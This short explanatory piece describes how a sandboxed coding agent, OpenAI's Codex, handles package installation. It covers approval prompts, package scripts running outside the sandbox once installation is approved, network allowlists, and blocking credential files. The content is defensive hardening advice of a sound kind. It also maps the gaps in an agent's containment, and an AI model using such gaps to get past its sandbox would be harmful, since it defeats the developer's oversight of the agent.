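Most projects need to install packages, which usually fails without network access. OpenAI's Codex asks for approval when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and the user or Auto-review decides. If either approves, the installation runs outside the sandbox, including any scripts in the packages. The sandbox therefore protects the rest of the session well, but it doesn't protect against package installation, one of the riskiest steps.

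An allowlist keeps the installation inside the sandbox. It can't block a malicious package on the approved registry, but it can limit what the package does. For instance, the harmful versions of axios relied on a download from elsewhere, which the sandbox would have blocked. The same restriction also blocks legitimate packages that download part of their software from another site.

In all three configurations, a mistaken command can also change the project's code. The sandbox limits what that code can do during the session, but not what it can do when the developer later runs it in an ordinary terminal. The developer still has to review the changes before running the code there.

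For an unfamiliar repository, the allowlist seems the best of the three, as long as the user also blocks access to credential files. The user can install the compiler or start a local database themselves, then let the agent continue in the sandbox. This takes a few minutes and the user has to understand the steps, but the agent never needs access to the rest of the computer.
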